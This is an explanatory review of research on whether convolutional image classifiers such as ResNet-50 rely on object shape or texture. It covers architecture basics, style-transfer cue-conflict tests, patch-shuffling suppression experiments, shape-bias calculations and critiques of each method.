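# Do convolutional networks use object shape? What their internal features can and cannot show

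## Convolutional networks and the meanings of shape

A convolutional neural network is a computer program that takes in an image and outputs an answer, most often the name of the object in it. The program processes the image through many layers of small pattern detectors, which develop through training rather than being designed by engineers. A training procedure runs labelled photographs through the network and gradually adjusts its numerical weights until the answers match the labels. These networks came to dominate computer vision after 2012, and neuroscientists have used them as models of human and monkey vision.

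People recognise objects mainly by shape, which is why a line drawing of a cat still looks like a cat. Researchers have disagreed for years about whether convolutional networks do the same. Some of the disagreement is about evidence, but much of it arises because the words "shape" and "use" have different meanings in different papers.

### From a photograph to a score

In their review *Deep learning*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) follow a photograph of a Samoyed, a white dog that looks rather like a wolf, through a typical network. The digital photograph consists of three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network used throughout the research on shape, takes grids of 224 × 224 numbers.

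Its first layer lays a 7 × 7 window over the image and computes a weighted sum of the 147 numbers inside (49 pixels in three colours). It then shifts the window and computes the sum again with the same weights, and so on across the whole image. This operation is a convolution. The layer repeats it with 64 different sets of weights, and each set makes up one unit, also called a channel. The number that a unit outputs at a given position is its activation there. If we leave aside some rescaling steps and the size of the shift, the activation of unit $k$ at position $(x,y)$ is

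$$a_k(x,y)=\max\Big(0,\;b_k+\sum_{c}\sum_{i,j}w_{k,c,i,j}\,a_c(x+i,\,y+j)\Big)$$

where $a_c$ are the channels of the layer below (the three colours, for the first layer), $w$ are the weights and $b_k$ is a constant. The outer function, which turns every negative sum into zero, is the rectified linear unit or ReLU. Suppose that a unit has positive weights on one side of a slanting line and negative weights on the other. Its activation will be high along the Samoyed's back, where white fur meets a dark background, and close to zero inside an evenly lit patch of fur. The weights stay the same at every position because, as LeCun and colleagues explain, a motif that appears in one part of an image could appear anywhere.

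Pooling layers then shrink the activation maps. Max pooling keeps only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood, so the output hardly changes if the dog's ear moves by a pixel or two. Each position in a pooled map summarises a patch of the image, and the next convolution combines a window of these positions. The region of the image that can affect a unit, called its receptive field, therefore grows from layer to layer. In ResNet-50, it measures 7 × 7 pixels in the first layer and covers the whole image by the last.

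ResNet-50 has become a stock part, which engineers apply to problems far from dogs. *Deep Feature Optimization for Enhanced Fish Freshness Assessment* (2025) describes its layout: an opening convolution and max pooling, then four stages of convolutions, then an average over positions and a final classifier. *Assessing the Impact of Image Super Resolution on White Blood Cell Classification* (2025) gives the sizes. The maps shrink from 112 × 112 to 7 × 7 while the number of units rises; the last stage has 2,048. (Some papers count the opening convolution as a stage of its own, and so call the last one stage five.)

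Averaging over positions leaves one number per unit. The final classifier, a fully connected layer, computes a score $s_k$ for each category as a weighted sum of all 2,048 numbers. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, $p_k=e^{s_k}/\sum_j e^{s_j}$. In an example from LeCun and colleagues, the scores are 16 for Samoyed, 5.7 for papillon, 2.7 for Pomeranian and 0.4 for white wolf. Under a softmax, Samoyed's lead of 10.3 makes it about 30,000 times as probable as papillon.

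The averaging step discards the location of each unit's responses, so a unit that responds to ears contributes the same amount whether the ears are on the dog's head or beside its tail. The network's answer can therefore depend on how the parts are arranged only if the arrangement already affects the activations of the last convolutional units. Their receptive fields are wide enough to allow this but don't guarantee it, because a unit can receive input from the whole image and still respond only to fur.

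Most of the networks in this literature learned from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The usual training set has 1.2 million of them in 1,000 categories, according to Kriegeskorte (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks*, a review for vision scientists. Three networks come up repeatedly:

- AlexNet, with five convolutional and three fully connected layers, won the ImageNet competition of 2012 by a large margin and began the dominance of neural networks in computer vision.
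- InceptionV1, or GoogLeNet, is the 22-layer network that Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) presented in *Going Deeper with Convolutions*. Its modules run convolutions of several sizes side by side and merge the results, as *A Non-Technical Survey on Deep Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2018) explains.
- ResNet-50 belongs to the family that He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. Shortcuts add the input of each block of layers to its output, so that the block has to learn only the difference, and this makes very deep networks easier to train.

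### What papers mean by shape

In *Shape or Texture*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) use "shape" to mean an object's two-dimensional silhouette, regardless of the object's class. The silhouette is in effect a mask that marks which pixels belong to the object and which to the background. If the Samoyed were filled in with solid black on a white background, only its silhouette would remain.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) defines an object's shape more broadly, as the set of contours that describe its three-dimensional form. These include contours inside the outline, such as the line of the muzzle or the edge of a foreleg against the chest, which the black cut-out lacks. Whether a network counts as using shape can therefore depend on the definition. In one example from Islam and colleagues, a network trained to favour shape correctly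 labelled a picture as a bird, although the readout they trained on its activations recovered only part of the bird's silhouette.

Shape can also mean the arrangement of an object's parts. Cutting the photograph into squares and shuffling them leaves the ears and paws mostly intact but destroys the dog's overall form. The clearest examples are Navon figures, which are large letters built from small copies of a different letter. The psychologist David Navon introduced them in the 1970s, and Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) used them in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*. In a large H made of small S's, every stroke belongs to an S, and only the arrangement of the S's forms the H.

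Local shape survives the shuffling. It consists of contours and small parts, such as a curve, a corner or an ear, wherever they lie. Global shape is the overall form of the object, including the arrangement of its parts. An ear detector can fairly be called a shape detector in the ordinary sense, but it is evidence about local shape only. Findings that seem to conflict often do so much less once we identify which kind of shape each experiment measured.

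### Texture, and how to replace it

Texture is surface pattern that local statistics can describe without specifying where each element lies. Geirhos and colleagues define it by "spatially stationary statistics", which are about the same wherever in the region they are measured. Fur and elephant skin fit this definition, and so does a picture packed with bottles, even though a single bottle has a shape. Hermann and colleagues also use the term broadly, to include small repeating units and surface noise. The border between texture and local shape is therefore blurred, which affects style transfer, the main tool for separating shape from texture.

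Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015) introduced the technique in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*. It takes two pictures, say a photograph of a town and a painting, and feeds both to a network already trained on object recognition. From the photograph it records the activations in a fairly deep layer, which reflect the objects and their layout. From the painting it records, at several layers, how strongly each pair of units is active at the same places. If $F_{ik}$ is the activation of unit $i$ at position $k$, this measure for units $i$ and $j$ is

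$$G_{ij}=\sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk}.$$

The sum runs over all positions, so shuffling them would not change $G$. $G$ therefore captures texture but not global arrangement. The algorithm then starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to bring the image's deep activations close to those of the photograph and its $G$ values close to those of the painting. The resulting image shows the town in the painting's brushwork.

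Gatys and colleagues acknowledge that the separation is imperfect, because usually no image satisfies both demands exactly. "Style" also includes some local shape, since each position in a deep layer summarises a sizeable patch of the image and the shuffling leaves whatever lies within a patch intact. Gatys and colleagues found that the structures transferred with the style grow larger and more complex as they include deeper layers.

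Adjusting pixels one image at a time is slow. Huang and Belongie devised a method nearly a thousand times faster in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization* (2017). Their method, AdaIN for short, gives each unit's activations on the photograph the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ that the same unit has on the painting. *Artistic Neural Style Transfer Algorithms with Activation Smoothing* (2024) sets out the formula, which for a single activation $a$ amounts to

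$$a' = \sigma_{\text{style}}\,\frac{a-\mu_{\text{content}}}{\sigma_{\text{content}}}+\mu_{\text{style}}.$$

Suppose a unit has mean 2 and standard deviation 1 on the photograph, and mean 5 and standard deviation 3 on the painting. An activation of 4 on the photograph becomes 3 × (4 − 2) + 5 = 11. Places where the unit was more active than average remain so, which preserves the layout, while the unit's mean and standard deviation now match those on the painting. A second network, the decoder, turns the altered activations back into an image.

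Geirhos and colleagues ran AdaIN on all of ImageNet, using a randomly chosen painting as the style for each photograph, and named the result Stylized-ImageNet. A stylized image has its textures replaced but keeps its main contours. They also used the slower method of Gatys and colleagues to make cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one category with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They chose different methods for the two sets so that a network trained on one and tested on the other could not benefit from the quirks of a single technique.

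### Three claims about a network

The statement that a network "uses shape" can stand for any of these:

1. **A layer contains shape information.** Someone who has only the layer's activations can work out the object's shape from them. The usual test is to train a small classifier, called a probe, on the activations of the finished network. If the probe succeeds, the information is decodable.
2. **A unit responds to shape.** Its activation rises when a certain form is present and stays low when the form is absent, whatever the colour or surface.
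3. **The decision depends on shape.** If one changed the shape and held everything else fixed, the network's answer would change.

An invented case shows how far these can come apart. Imagine a network that sorts photographs into giraffes and zebras, with three units in its last layer. Unit N responds to a long neck on a four-legged body, whatever the coat. Unit P responds to brown patches and unit S to stripes. The classifier computes

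giraffe score = 3P + 0N  zebra score = 3S + 0N

For an ordinary giraffe, with N = 5, P = 4 and S = 0, the scores are 12 and 0, and the answer is correct. If the giraffe is painted with stripes, so that N = 5, P = 0 and S = 4, the scores become 0 and 12, and the answer is "zebra". Unit N responds to the neck in both cases, and a probe on this layer could distinguish long-necked from short-necked animals without error. But the neck has no influence on the answer, and deleting unit N would not change any classification.

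A trained network would rarely have a weight of exactly zero. If N has a weight of 0.5 in the giraffe score, the painted giraffe scores 2.5 against 12. Its shape then affects the score but not the decision. A network can depend on shape to different degrees, and experimenters have to say whether they are measuring a score or a decision.

A network's decision can depend on shape even when no single unit responds to shape, because the signal may be spread thinly over hundreds of units that each look meaningless on their own. The decision can't depend on shape if the layers that feed it hold no shape information, although a weak probe might miss information that is there. Hermann and colleagues distinguish the presence of shape information from its use, and report that later layers hold more of it than the classifications reflect.

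### The early belief in a hierarchy of shapes

In 2014 and 2015 most researchers would have said that convolutional networks recognise objects by shape. Zeiler and Fergus had recently published a method for picturing what activates a unit, and the pictures for deep units often showed recognisable parts of objects. A review by LeCun and colleagues gave the standard account, in which the first layer detects edges, the second detects motifs made of edges, and further layers assemble motifs into parts of familiar objects and parts into whole objects. They hedged the later steps somewhat, writing that the third layer "may" assemble parts and that later layers "would" detect objects. Elsewhere in the review they state without such hedges that parts form objects in natural images and that deep networks exploit this.

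Kriegeskorte went further in one respect. He wrote that the hierarchy appears to turn a spatial representation into a "shape-based and semantic" one, and that high-level units appear to represent shapes such as faces, animals and cars. But he defined shapes very loosely, as "luminance- and color-defined features of various levels of complexity". A patch of spotted fur is also such a feature, so a detector for leopard skin might count as a shape detector.

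When Geirhos and colleagues named this view the "shape hypothesis" in 2018, they quoted both reviews but left out Kriegeskorte's sentence with the definition and the "would" from LeCun and colleagues. The hypothesis they tested is therefore somewhat firmer than either review had made it. Still, many people seem to have held it, and Islam and colleagues describe the same intuition, that the hierarchy lets networks recognise complex object shapes.

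Comparisons with the brain gave further, though indirect, support to the view that convolutional networks use shape. LeCun and colleagues cite a result in which a network's high-level units accounted for half of the variance in the responses of 160 neurons in a monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. If humans recognise objects by shape, and the networks resemble the primate visual system, it was natural to suppose that the networks use shape too. The support is indirect because two systems can agree on many responses and still differ in what drives them.

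The pictures were weaker evidence than they seemed, as Kriegeskorte acknowledged. His figure shows 20 units, four from each of five layers, and he warns that such units were selected because they "confirm a theoretical bias for interpretable selectivities". Units like these might be the exception, and nobody knew whether the network needed them. At best, the pictures showed that some chosen units respond to something shape-like in some chosen images. They did not show what the network's final answer depended on. When Geirhos and colleagues tested that directly, they found that networks trained on ImageNet favoured texture.

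## Establishing what the network's answers depend on

Researchers need to know what a network does before they inspect its internals, or they may explain something that never happens. Suppose a researcher finds a unit in ResNet-50 that responds to the outlines of cats, and concludes that the network recognises cats by outline. If the same network labels an image of a cat with elephant skin "elephant", the researcher must at least revise that conclusion. Researchers can establish such facts with behavioural tests, in which they change the image and record the network's answer. Any account of the internals has to fit the results.

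These tests give direct evidence only about the network's decision. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) describe the latency problem, in which a network that classifies by texture whenever texture is available may still hold shape information that a stronger cue outweighs.

Experimenters mostly change the image in one of two ways. They either combine the shape of one object with the texture of another and see which one the network's answer matches, or they remove shape or texture and count how many answers go wrong. The first method measures preference and the second measures dependence, and these can differ because a network may favor texture when the two conflict but still answer correctly without it. This difference explains much of the disagreement over the results.

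### Early evidence for shape

In *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016) removed visual cues from drawings of 61 common objects. They tested three networks, including GoogLeNet, on colour, greyscale and solid silhouette versions. The networks named 80–90% of the coloured drawings correctly. Their accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points on the greyscale versions and by another 30 on the silhouettes, to roughly 40%. People, who saw each drawing for a tenth of a second, also did considerably worse on silhouettes but still outperformed the networks.

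Nobody had trained these networks on drawings, so 40% from an outline alone is a good score, and it's hard to see how a network could reach it without using shape of some kind. Some mistakes also suggest that the networks use shape, such as "grasshopper" for a bee, but others don't, such as "whistle" for a lion.

Kubilius and colleagues also compared nine invented shapes that varied in their proportions (tall, square or wide) and their type of contour (spiky, smooth or cube-like). People grouped the shapes by type of contour, and so did the upper layers of the networks, with similar contours producing similar activations. The researchers reasonably describe this as a human-like sensitivity to shape. But a spiky contour is a local property, unlike an object's overall proportions, so the networks agreed with people on a set of shapes that people themselves grouped by a local property.

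A year later Ritter and colleagues reported that networks have a "shape bias" like that of children. According to Geirhos and colleagues, they found that shape matters more than colour in the networks' classifications, but another group found evidence to the contrary. Either way, comparing shape with colour doesn't show whether networks rely more on shape or on texture.

### Silhouettes, figurines and scrambled parts

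Baker and colleagues ran five experiments on AlexNet and VGG-19, a 19-layer network that did better than AlexNet throughout. In the first, they filled 40 silhouettes with the surface of a different object, such as a teapot covered in golf-ball dimples or a camel with a zebra's coat. VGG-19's first choice matched the shape for 5 images, the texture for 4 and neither for the other 31. On average, the correct shape label ranked 209th out of 1,000. VGG-19 labelled an aeroplane covered in otter fur "hatchet", with "nail" and "hook" close behind.

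The network gave the shape label a higher probability than the texture label for 14 of the 20 artefacts, but for only 3 of the 20 animals. Baker and colleagues suggest that training may teach a network to discount the surfaces of artefacts, because sofas come in many kinds of upholstery while leopards all have much the same fur. Another reason they suggest is that artefacts tend to have distinctive small parts, such as the claw of a hammer, whereas four-legged animals differ from one another mainly in their proportions.

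The second and third experiments removed the objects' normal surface altogether. On 20 photographs of glass figurines, neither network's first choice was ever right, and VGG-19 had the correct label among its top five only twice, for a shark and a grand piano. It then failed on five more glass pianos. On 40 outline drawings, VGG-19's first choice was again never right, and the correct label was in its top five twice. Human observers had no trouble with any of these pictures.

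The outline drawings are limited evidence about whether the network can use shape, because few images in ImageNet look like thin black lines on a white page. Such a page does resemble an envelope with writing on it, and "envelope" was among VGG-19's top two labels for 14 of the 40 drawings. A network could mislabel drawings this way and still be able to use the outline of a solid object.

In the fourth experiment, VGG-19 put the right label in its top five for 20 of the 40 silhouettes from the first experiment, shown in plain black on white. The silhouettes all had the same colouring, so only their contours distinguished them. When Baker and colleagues traced the outlines of the same silhouettes, the score dropped to 3. Colour also mattered. The score was 7 for white figures on black and 9 for red figures on white, and the network labelled a red cannon "fire engine".

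One of the failures gave Baker and colleagues their main hypothesis. A silhouette of a bear had a simplified contour, made mostly of straight lines, that doesn't confuse people. VGG-19's top answers included "warplane", "stretcher" and "studio couch". None of these has the overall shape of a bear, but they all have straight edges joined by short curves. The researchers proposed that the networks use local contour features and ignore how those features fit together.

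To test this, they took six silhouettes that VGG-19 classified correctly and altered each in two ways. First, they rearranged the parts, which kept most of the local contour but destroyed the overall form. VGG-19 still had the right label in its top five for five of the six, and for the sixth, a shirt, it gave "sweatshirt". People correctly named 23% of the scrambled objects after a one-second look and 37% with unlimited time. Second, they kept the overall form but gave the contour a sawtooth edge. VGG-19 failed on all six of these, while people named 92% correctly after a one-second look.

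This reversal is striking, but it rests on six images and one network, and its two halves differ in strength. A sawtooth edge removes the old local contour but adds a misleading new one. VGG-19 often labeled the sawtooth images as poodles or terriers, apparently because the jagged edge looked like curly fur. This result shows that a wrong local cue can override a correct global form. Scrambling cut the probability of the right label by a factor of about 2.3 on average, so the arrangement, or some longer stretch of contour that the cuts broke, must have made some difference.

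The paper concludes that such networks "do not appear to represent global shape at all". This claim is about what the layers contain, and by the latency argument these experiments can't establish it. The claim in the paper's title, which is about classification, has much better support.

### Putting shape and texture in conflict

Geirhos and colleagues also started with single cues. They tested people and four networks on photographs of objects against a white background, greyscale versions of those photographs, and close-ups of textures. Almost all of them classified almost every image correctly. The networks fell well behind people on silhouettes and further behind on edge drawings. As with the outlines above, this could be because the networks were unfamiliar with such images, so the researchers turned to cue-conflict images, whose statistics are closer to those of photographs.

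They made 1,280 of these images by style transfer, from objects and textures that all four networks had classified correctly. For the original photograph of a cat, ResNet-50 gave "tabby cat" a probability of 71%. For the same cat in elephant skin, it gave "Indian elephant" 64%, and its top three answers included no kind of cat. Human participants saw each image for a fraction of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then clicked on one of 16 categories. Their instructions favoured neither shape nor texture.

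Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16, a close relative of VGG-19. Another group of people still showed a substantial bias towards shape after being told to ignore it and pick the texture.

Geirhos and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, whose painted textures carry no information about the category. The network's shape bias was 81%. It classified only 60.2% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 76.1% for the standard version, but training on both sets and then fine-tuning on ordinary photographs raised accuracy to 76.7%. ResNet-50's reliance on texture after standard training is therefore not due to an inability to classify by shape.

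It is less clear what the shape cue consists of. A cat-shaped cue-conflict image contains ears, whiskers and paws as well as their arrangement, and the answer "cat" could rest on any of these. Neither the 22% nor the 81% measures global shape in the strict sense, although Geirhos and colleagues contrast local textures with "global object shapes" in their conclusion.

### Calculating shape bias

Hermann and colleagues repeated the test with their own ResNet-50 and published the raw shares behind the percentage. If $s$ is the share of images that the network classifies by shape and $t$ the share that it classifies by texture, then

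$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{s}{s+t}.$$

They used 1,200 images, leaving out the 80 in which shape and texture came from the same category. ResNet-50 matched the shape in 11.7% of cases and the texture in 48.4%, so

$$\frac{11.7}{11.7+48.4}=\frac{11.7}{60.1}\approx 19.5\%.$$

The remaining 39.9% of answers matched neither cue, and the formula leaves them out. It would be a mistake to read "shape bias 19.5%" as saying that the network classified the other 80.5% of the images by texture. I​t did so for just under half of them. (The gap between 19.5% and the 22.1% of Geirhos and colleagues is small, and the two groups used separately trained networks.)

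Leaving out the failures can produce odd results. In the first experiment of Baker and colleagues, VGG-19 matched the shape in 5 of 40 images and the texture in 4. By this formula, its shape bias is 5/9, or 56%. Hermann and colleagues call any network above 50% "shape-biased", so VGG-19 would qualify even though it got the shape right only one time in eight. Nine answers are too few to support a percentage, but the example shows why the two raw shares should always accompany the ratio.

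### How training changes the figure

To find out where the texture bias comes from, Hermann and colleagues first tested whether shape is harder for networks to learn than texture. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 from scratch on images with conflicting cues, with either the shape or the texture as the correct answer. The cleanest comparison used Navon letters, which are large letters made of small ones, because both cues come from the same 26 letters and differ only in scale. Both networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet learned it faster and from fewer examples.

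Researchers then suspected that the standard way of training networks on ImageNet discourages them from using shape. It shows the network a random crop covering 8% to 100% of each photograph, stretched to full size. A small crop of a dog may show only fur, but the label is still "dog", so training rewards the network for recognising fur. Such crops often don't show the dog's overall shape, so the network can't learn it from them. Replacing random crops with central ones raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%, but lowered its ImageNet accuracy by about six points.

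Some other changes to the training images, known as augmentations, also raised shape bias. Random colour distortion, blur and added noise, which all make surface detail less reliable, each raised it when used alone. Rotating the images by quarter turns had no effect. The effects added up, as the following figures for ResNet-50 show. Each row keeps the changes in the rows above it, and the "neither" column is the remainder after the two kinds of match.

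| Change in training | Shape match | Texture match | Neither | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 11.7% | 48.4% | 39.9% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion | 15.3% | 44.2% | 40.5% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur and noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 44.4% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the image | 29.1% | 30.7% | 40.2% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Augmentations on 75% of images, not 50% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 39.6% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
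| Training three times as long | 38.3% | 23.3% | 38.4% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The final network does answer by shape more often. Its shape matches more than tripled, and the share of answers that matched neither cue stayed near 40%. Its higher shape bias therefore doesn't come merely from a collapse in texture matches, which can also raise the ratio. The network reached a shape bias of 62.2% without training on any stylized pictures.

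The gain looks smaller on other tests. Accuracy on hand-drawn sketches of the ImageNet categories rose from 22.4% to 30.5%, which is useful but far from a tripling. As with the stylized training, we can't tell from the cue-conflict images whether the network learned to use whole forms or only became better at using contours.

### Doubts about cue-conflict images

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to the way Geirhos and colleagues built and ran their test:

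- The texture cue carries more than texture. It brings along colour and pieces of contour, so that an image with a chair "texture" may contain recognisable bits of chair.
- Style transfer covers the background as well as the object. The network adds up evidence over all positions, and the texture category gets more positions than the shape category.
- Human participants answered by clicking on icons that were themselves silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape when they were unsure.

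The second objection has some independent support. In a control, Geirhos and colleagues cut the texture to fit the object's silhouette and left the background white, and the networks' texture bias was weaker. Baker and colleagues also confined texture to the object by filling silhouettes with it, and VGG-19 gave the texture label the higher probability in only 23 of 40 cases. The third objection affects only the figure for humans. Even if the icons account for some of the 95.9%, they don't explain why ResNet-50 called the cat an elephant.

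*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the cue-conflict images themselves. If the shape cue were sound, the categories in which networks recognise it well should also be the ones they recognise well from silhouettes and edge drawings. Success with the shape cue correlated mainly with success on edge drawings and did not track success on silhouettes. The texture cue, which should have been unrelated to either, also correlated with shape. The "shape" in these images therefore seems to be largely local contour, some of which is also present in the "texture".

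They also asked 88 people to identify the cues and measured agreement among their answers with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.73 for the shape cues and 0.29 for the texture cues. This casts some doubt on the human figure as well, since people may pick the shape partly because they can't tell what the texture is meant to be.

A network's measured shape bias also depends heavily on which answers the test allows. ResNet-50 chooses among 1,000 categories, but the cue-conflict test considers only 16 broad ones. If the network ranks "rabbit" first, "cat" second and "dog" third for an image with a cat's shape, and the test has no rabbit category, the answer is recorded as "cat" and counted as a shape answer, even though the network ranked it second. Across the convolutional networks that Kim and colleagues examined, average accuracy was 4%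 for shape and 21% for texture with all categories allowed, and 20% and 30% with the restricted set. Texture is ahead both times, but putting these averages into the shape-bias formula gives 16% with all categories and 40% with the restricted set, for the same networks and images.

The proposed replacement, REFINED-BIAS, scores sensitivity to each cue separately, by how high the correct label ranks among all the categories. It uses 20 categories, chosen so that people can recognise ten from shape (a clock, an hourglass) and ten from texture (a strawberry, brain coral). Convolutional networks averaged 46% accuracy on its shape cues and 63% on its texture cues, so its images are much easier to recognise than those in the test it would replace. However, REFINED-BIAS defines shape to include both the overall outline and distinctive small parts, so a high shape score would not show whether a network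 uses global shape.

### Removing a cue instead

Burgert and colleagues don't use images whose shape and texture conflict. In their view, a network might follow texture in such images because texture stands out more, yet still classify ordinary photographs well without it.

In a version of the earlier imaginary giraffe-and-zebra classifier, the long-neck unit N has a weight of 2. The giraffe score is 3P + 2N, where P stands for brown patches, and the zebra score is 3S, where S stands for stripes. An ordinary giraffe with P = 4 and N = 5 scores 22 against 0. If its patches are replaced with stripes (P = 0, S = 4), it scores 10 against 12, and the answer is "zebra". With a plain coat, it scores 10 against 0, and the answer is "giraffe". With its patches but a hidden neck, it scores 12 against 0, and the answer is again "giraffe". The conflict test correctly gives this classifier a shape bias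 of zero on the striped giraffe, and the removal test correctly shows that it can recognize a giraffe from its neck or its patches alone.

For the main experiment, Burgert and colleagues collected 50 photographs for each of 16 categories and suppressed one feature at a time. They weakened texture with a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with neighbours of similar colour, smoothing out fur but preserving strong edges. They removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. To suppress shape, they cut each photograph into a grid of squares and shuffled them. They treated a 3 × 3 grid as suppressing global shape and a 6 × 6 grid as suppressing local shape. Twenty people took the same test, this time choosing from written category names rather than icons.

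The table below shows accuracy for each network and for the people as a share of their own accuracy on the untouched photographs. The middle column shows a ResNet-50 trained with a newer recipe that includes longer training and heavier augmentation.

| Suppressed feature | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, recent recipe | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture (bilateral filter) | 79.5% | 86.7% | 97.9% |
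| Colour (greyscale) | 92.4% | 94.8% | 99.9% |
| Global shape (3 × 3 shuffle) | 83.2% | 94.3% | 96.5% |
| Local shape (6 × 6 shuffle) | 27.6% | 61.8% | 76.3% |

The standard ResNet-50 keeps about 80% of its accuracy without texture and 83% without global shape, but only 28% without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mostly on local shape, and that the texture bias in the cue-conflict test may have reflected this dependence. Better training reduces it considerably without changing the architecture.

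People kept 76% of their accuracy on photographs cut into 36 shuffled pieces, but could name only about a quarter of the scrambled silhouettes in Baker and colleagues' experiment. The shuffled photographs still showed fur, feathers and colour, which people evidently use when the overall shape is gone. A fair comparison between people and networks has to allow that people, too, can recognise objects without global shape.

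### What patch shuffling removes

How much we can conclude from the 28% depends on whether a 6 × 6 shuffle isolates local shape, and there are several reasons to doubt that it does.

Both shape conditions cut the image into a grid and shuffle the squares, but one grid is finer than the other. On an image 224 pixels wide, the squares are about 75 pixels wide in the 3 × 3 grid and about 37 in the 6 × 6 grid. A 75-pixel square can hold a dog's entire head or the whole outline of a small bird, so the coarse shuffle may leave much of the global shape in place. The fine shuffle cuts more contours and scatters the parts more thoroughly. When accuracy falls from 83% to 28%, broken contours and lost arrangement may both have contributed, and the procedure can't separate their effects.

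Shuffling also adds straight borders between unrelated squares, which photographs don't contain. The 6 × 6 grid has ten such lines across the image and the 3 × 3 grid has four. As a control, Burgert and colleagues copied the two-pixel-wide strips along the borders of a shuffled image and pasted them onto the original photograph. The standard ResNet-50 kept 81% of its accuracy with the borders of a 4 × 4 grid, compared with 55% after actual shuffling. With an 8 × 8 grid, the figures were 54% and 7%.

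They correctly infer that borders alone don't explain the results, but on these figures the borders alone lower ResNet-50's accuracy between two-fifths and half as much as the complete shuffle does. Not all of this loss is an artefact, because the strips also interrupt real contours a little, as they point out. For the ResNet-50 with the recent recipe, the borders of a 4 × 4 grid brought accuracy down to 87%, and shuffling only lowered it to 84%. By contrast, ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network, kept 91% with the borders of an 8 × 8 grid and 35% after shuffling, so its loss must come almost entirely from the shuffling itself.

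Burgert and colleagues also measured texture and shape in the altered images to check that each operation removes what it should. Shuffling scored 1.0, the maximum, for preserving texture. This score is the amount of fine detail in the altered image divided by the amount in the original, capped at 1, so an image with many extra edges would also score 1.0.

The same measurements suggest that the comparison between shape and texture may be uneven. Images retained about 52% of their texture score after the bilateral filter and about 18% of their shape score after a 6 × 6 shuffle. The two scores aren't on a common scale, but the filter seems to have removed roughly half of the texture cue and the shuffle most of the shape cue, so we would expect the shuffle to reduce the network's performance more.

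The choice of photographs also matters, because most were ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with the greatest confidence. Several cues probably agree in such photographs, so a network can easily do without one of them. Telling apart 16 broad categories is also easier than telling apart breeds of dog. On all 1,000 ImageNet categories, ResNet-50 retained an average accuracy of 62% under texture suppression, rather than 80%. The fine shuffle still lowered accuracy more, leaving 24%, and this was true for 88% of the categories.

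Kim and colleagues criticise the study for not fully dealing with low-level texture and for still relying on ratios. I find the first criticism persuasive because the filter's effect was modest.

The second matters less because these ratios compare each network with its own accuracy on intact photographs, which the paper also reports.

### Is the bias built into convolution?

At the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Ali Kayyam of the chip company BrainChip argued that no amount of data will remove texture bias. In his slides, *CNNs Don't See Shape* (Kayyam, 2026), he traces the bias to convolution itself. Units with small receptive fields favour local statistics, and pooling discards the exact positions that define an object's overall shape. The abstract of the paper, *Position*, adds that apparent evidence for shape bias usually reflects "local fragments" rather than the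 structure of the object.

Kayyam criticizes both earlier methods, arguing that texture spills into the background in cue-conflict images and that suppression always leaves some of the cue behind. He instead trained small networks from scratch on 5,000 simple images, each 28 × 28 pixels. Each image showed either a square filled with stripes or a circle filled with dots, at a random size and position, so the networks could solve the task using either shape or texture. When he swapped the textures, the networks' answers followed texture. The networks also did better with texture alone than with shape alone.

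The design usefully keeps texture off the background and, unlike natural photographs, makes both cues equally predictive. But equally predictive cues aren't necessarily equally easy to learn. A square 10 pixels wide covers 100 pixels and a circle of the same width covers about 79, so the two shapes differ by about 21 pixels at the corners, whereas stripes and dots differ across the whole object. A network with no initial preference for either cue might well learn texture first.

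For comparison, Kayyam also tested a multilayer perceptron, which has no convolutions and no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, and a vision transformer, which combines information from across the image. Texture alone beat shape alone in both. Since a network without convolution shows the same pattern, convolution can hardly be the whole cause, and the stimuli are an obvious possible cause. A version of the convolutional network with sparser activations leaned more towards shape, which suggests that architecture has some influence, but this advantage disappeared on textured digits and clothing.

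Showing that data can't remove the bias requires holding the architecture fixed and varying the training data. Geirhos and colleagues and Hermann and colleagues each did this with ResNet-50 on full-size photographs, and its shape bias rose from about 20% to 81% in the first study and 62% in the second. Kayyam replies that such training changes the behaviour but leaves the mechanism intact, so the bias returns when the images change. That may be right, but an experiment that uses squares and circles and doesn't test an ImageNet-trained network can't establish it.

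### Disagreements about words and about facts

The titles of these papers contradict each other more than their data do. Geirhos and colleagues say that ImageNet-trained networks are biased towards texture, and Burgert and colleagues say that they are not. The first group means that the networks usually classify by texture when it conflicts with shape, and the second means that they can still classify photographs with weakened texture. One network can do both, as the giraffe classifier shows.

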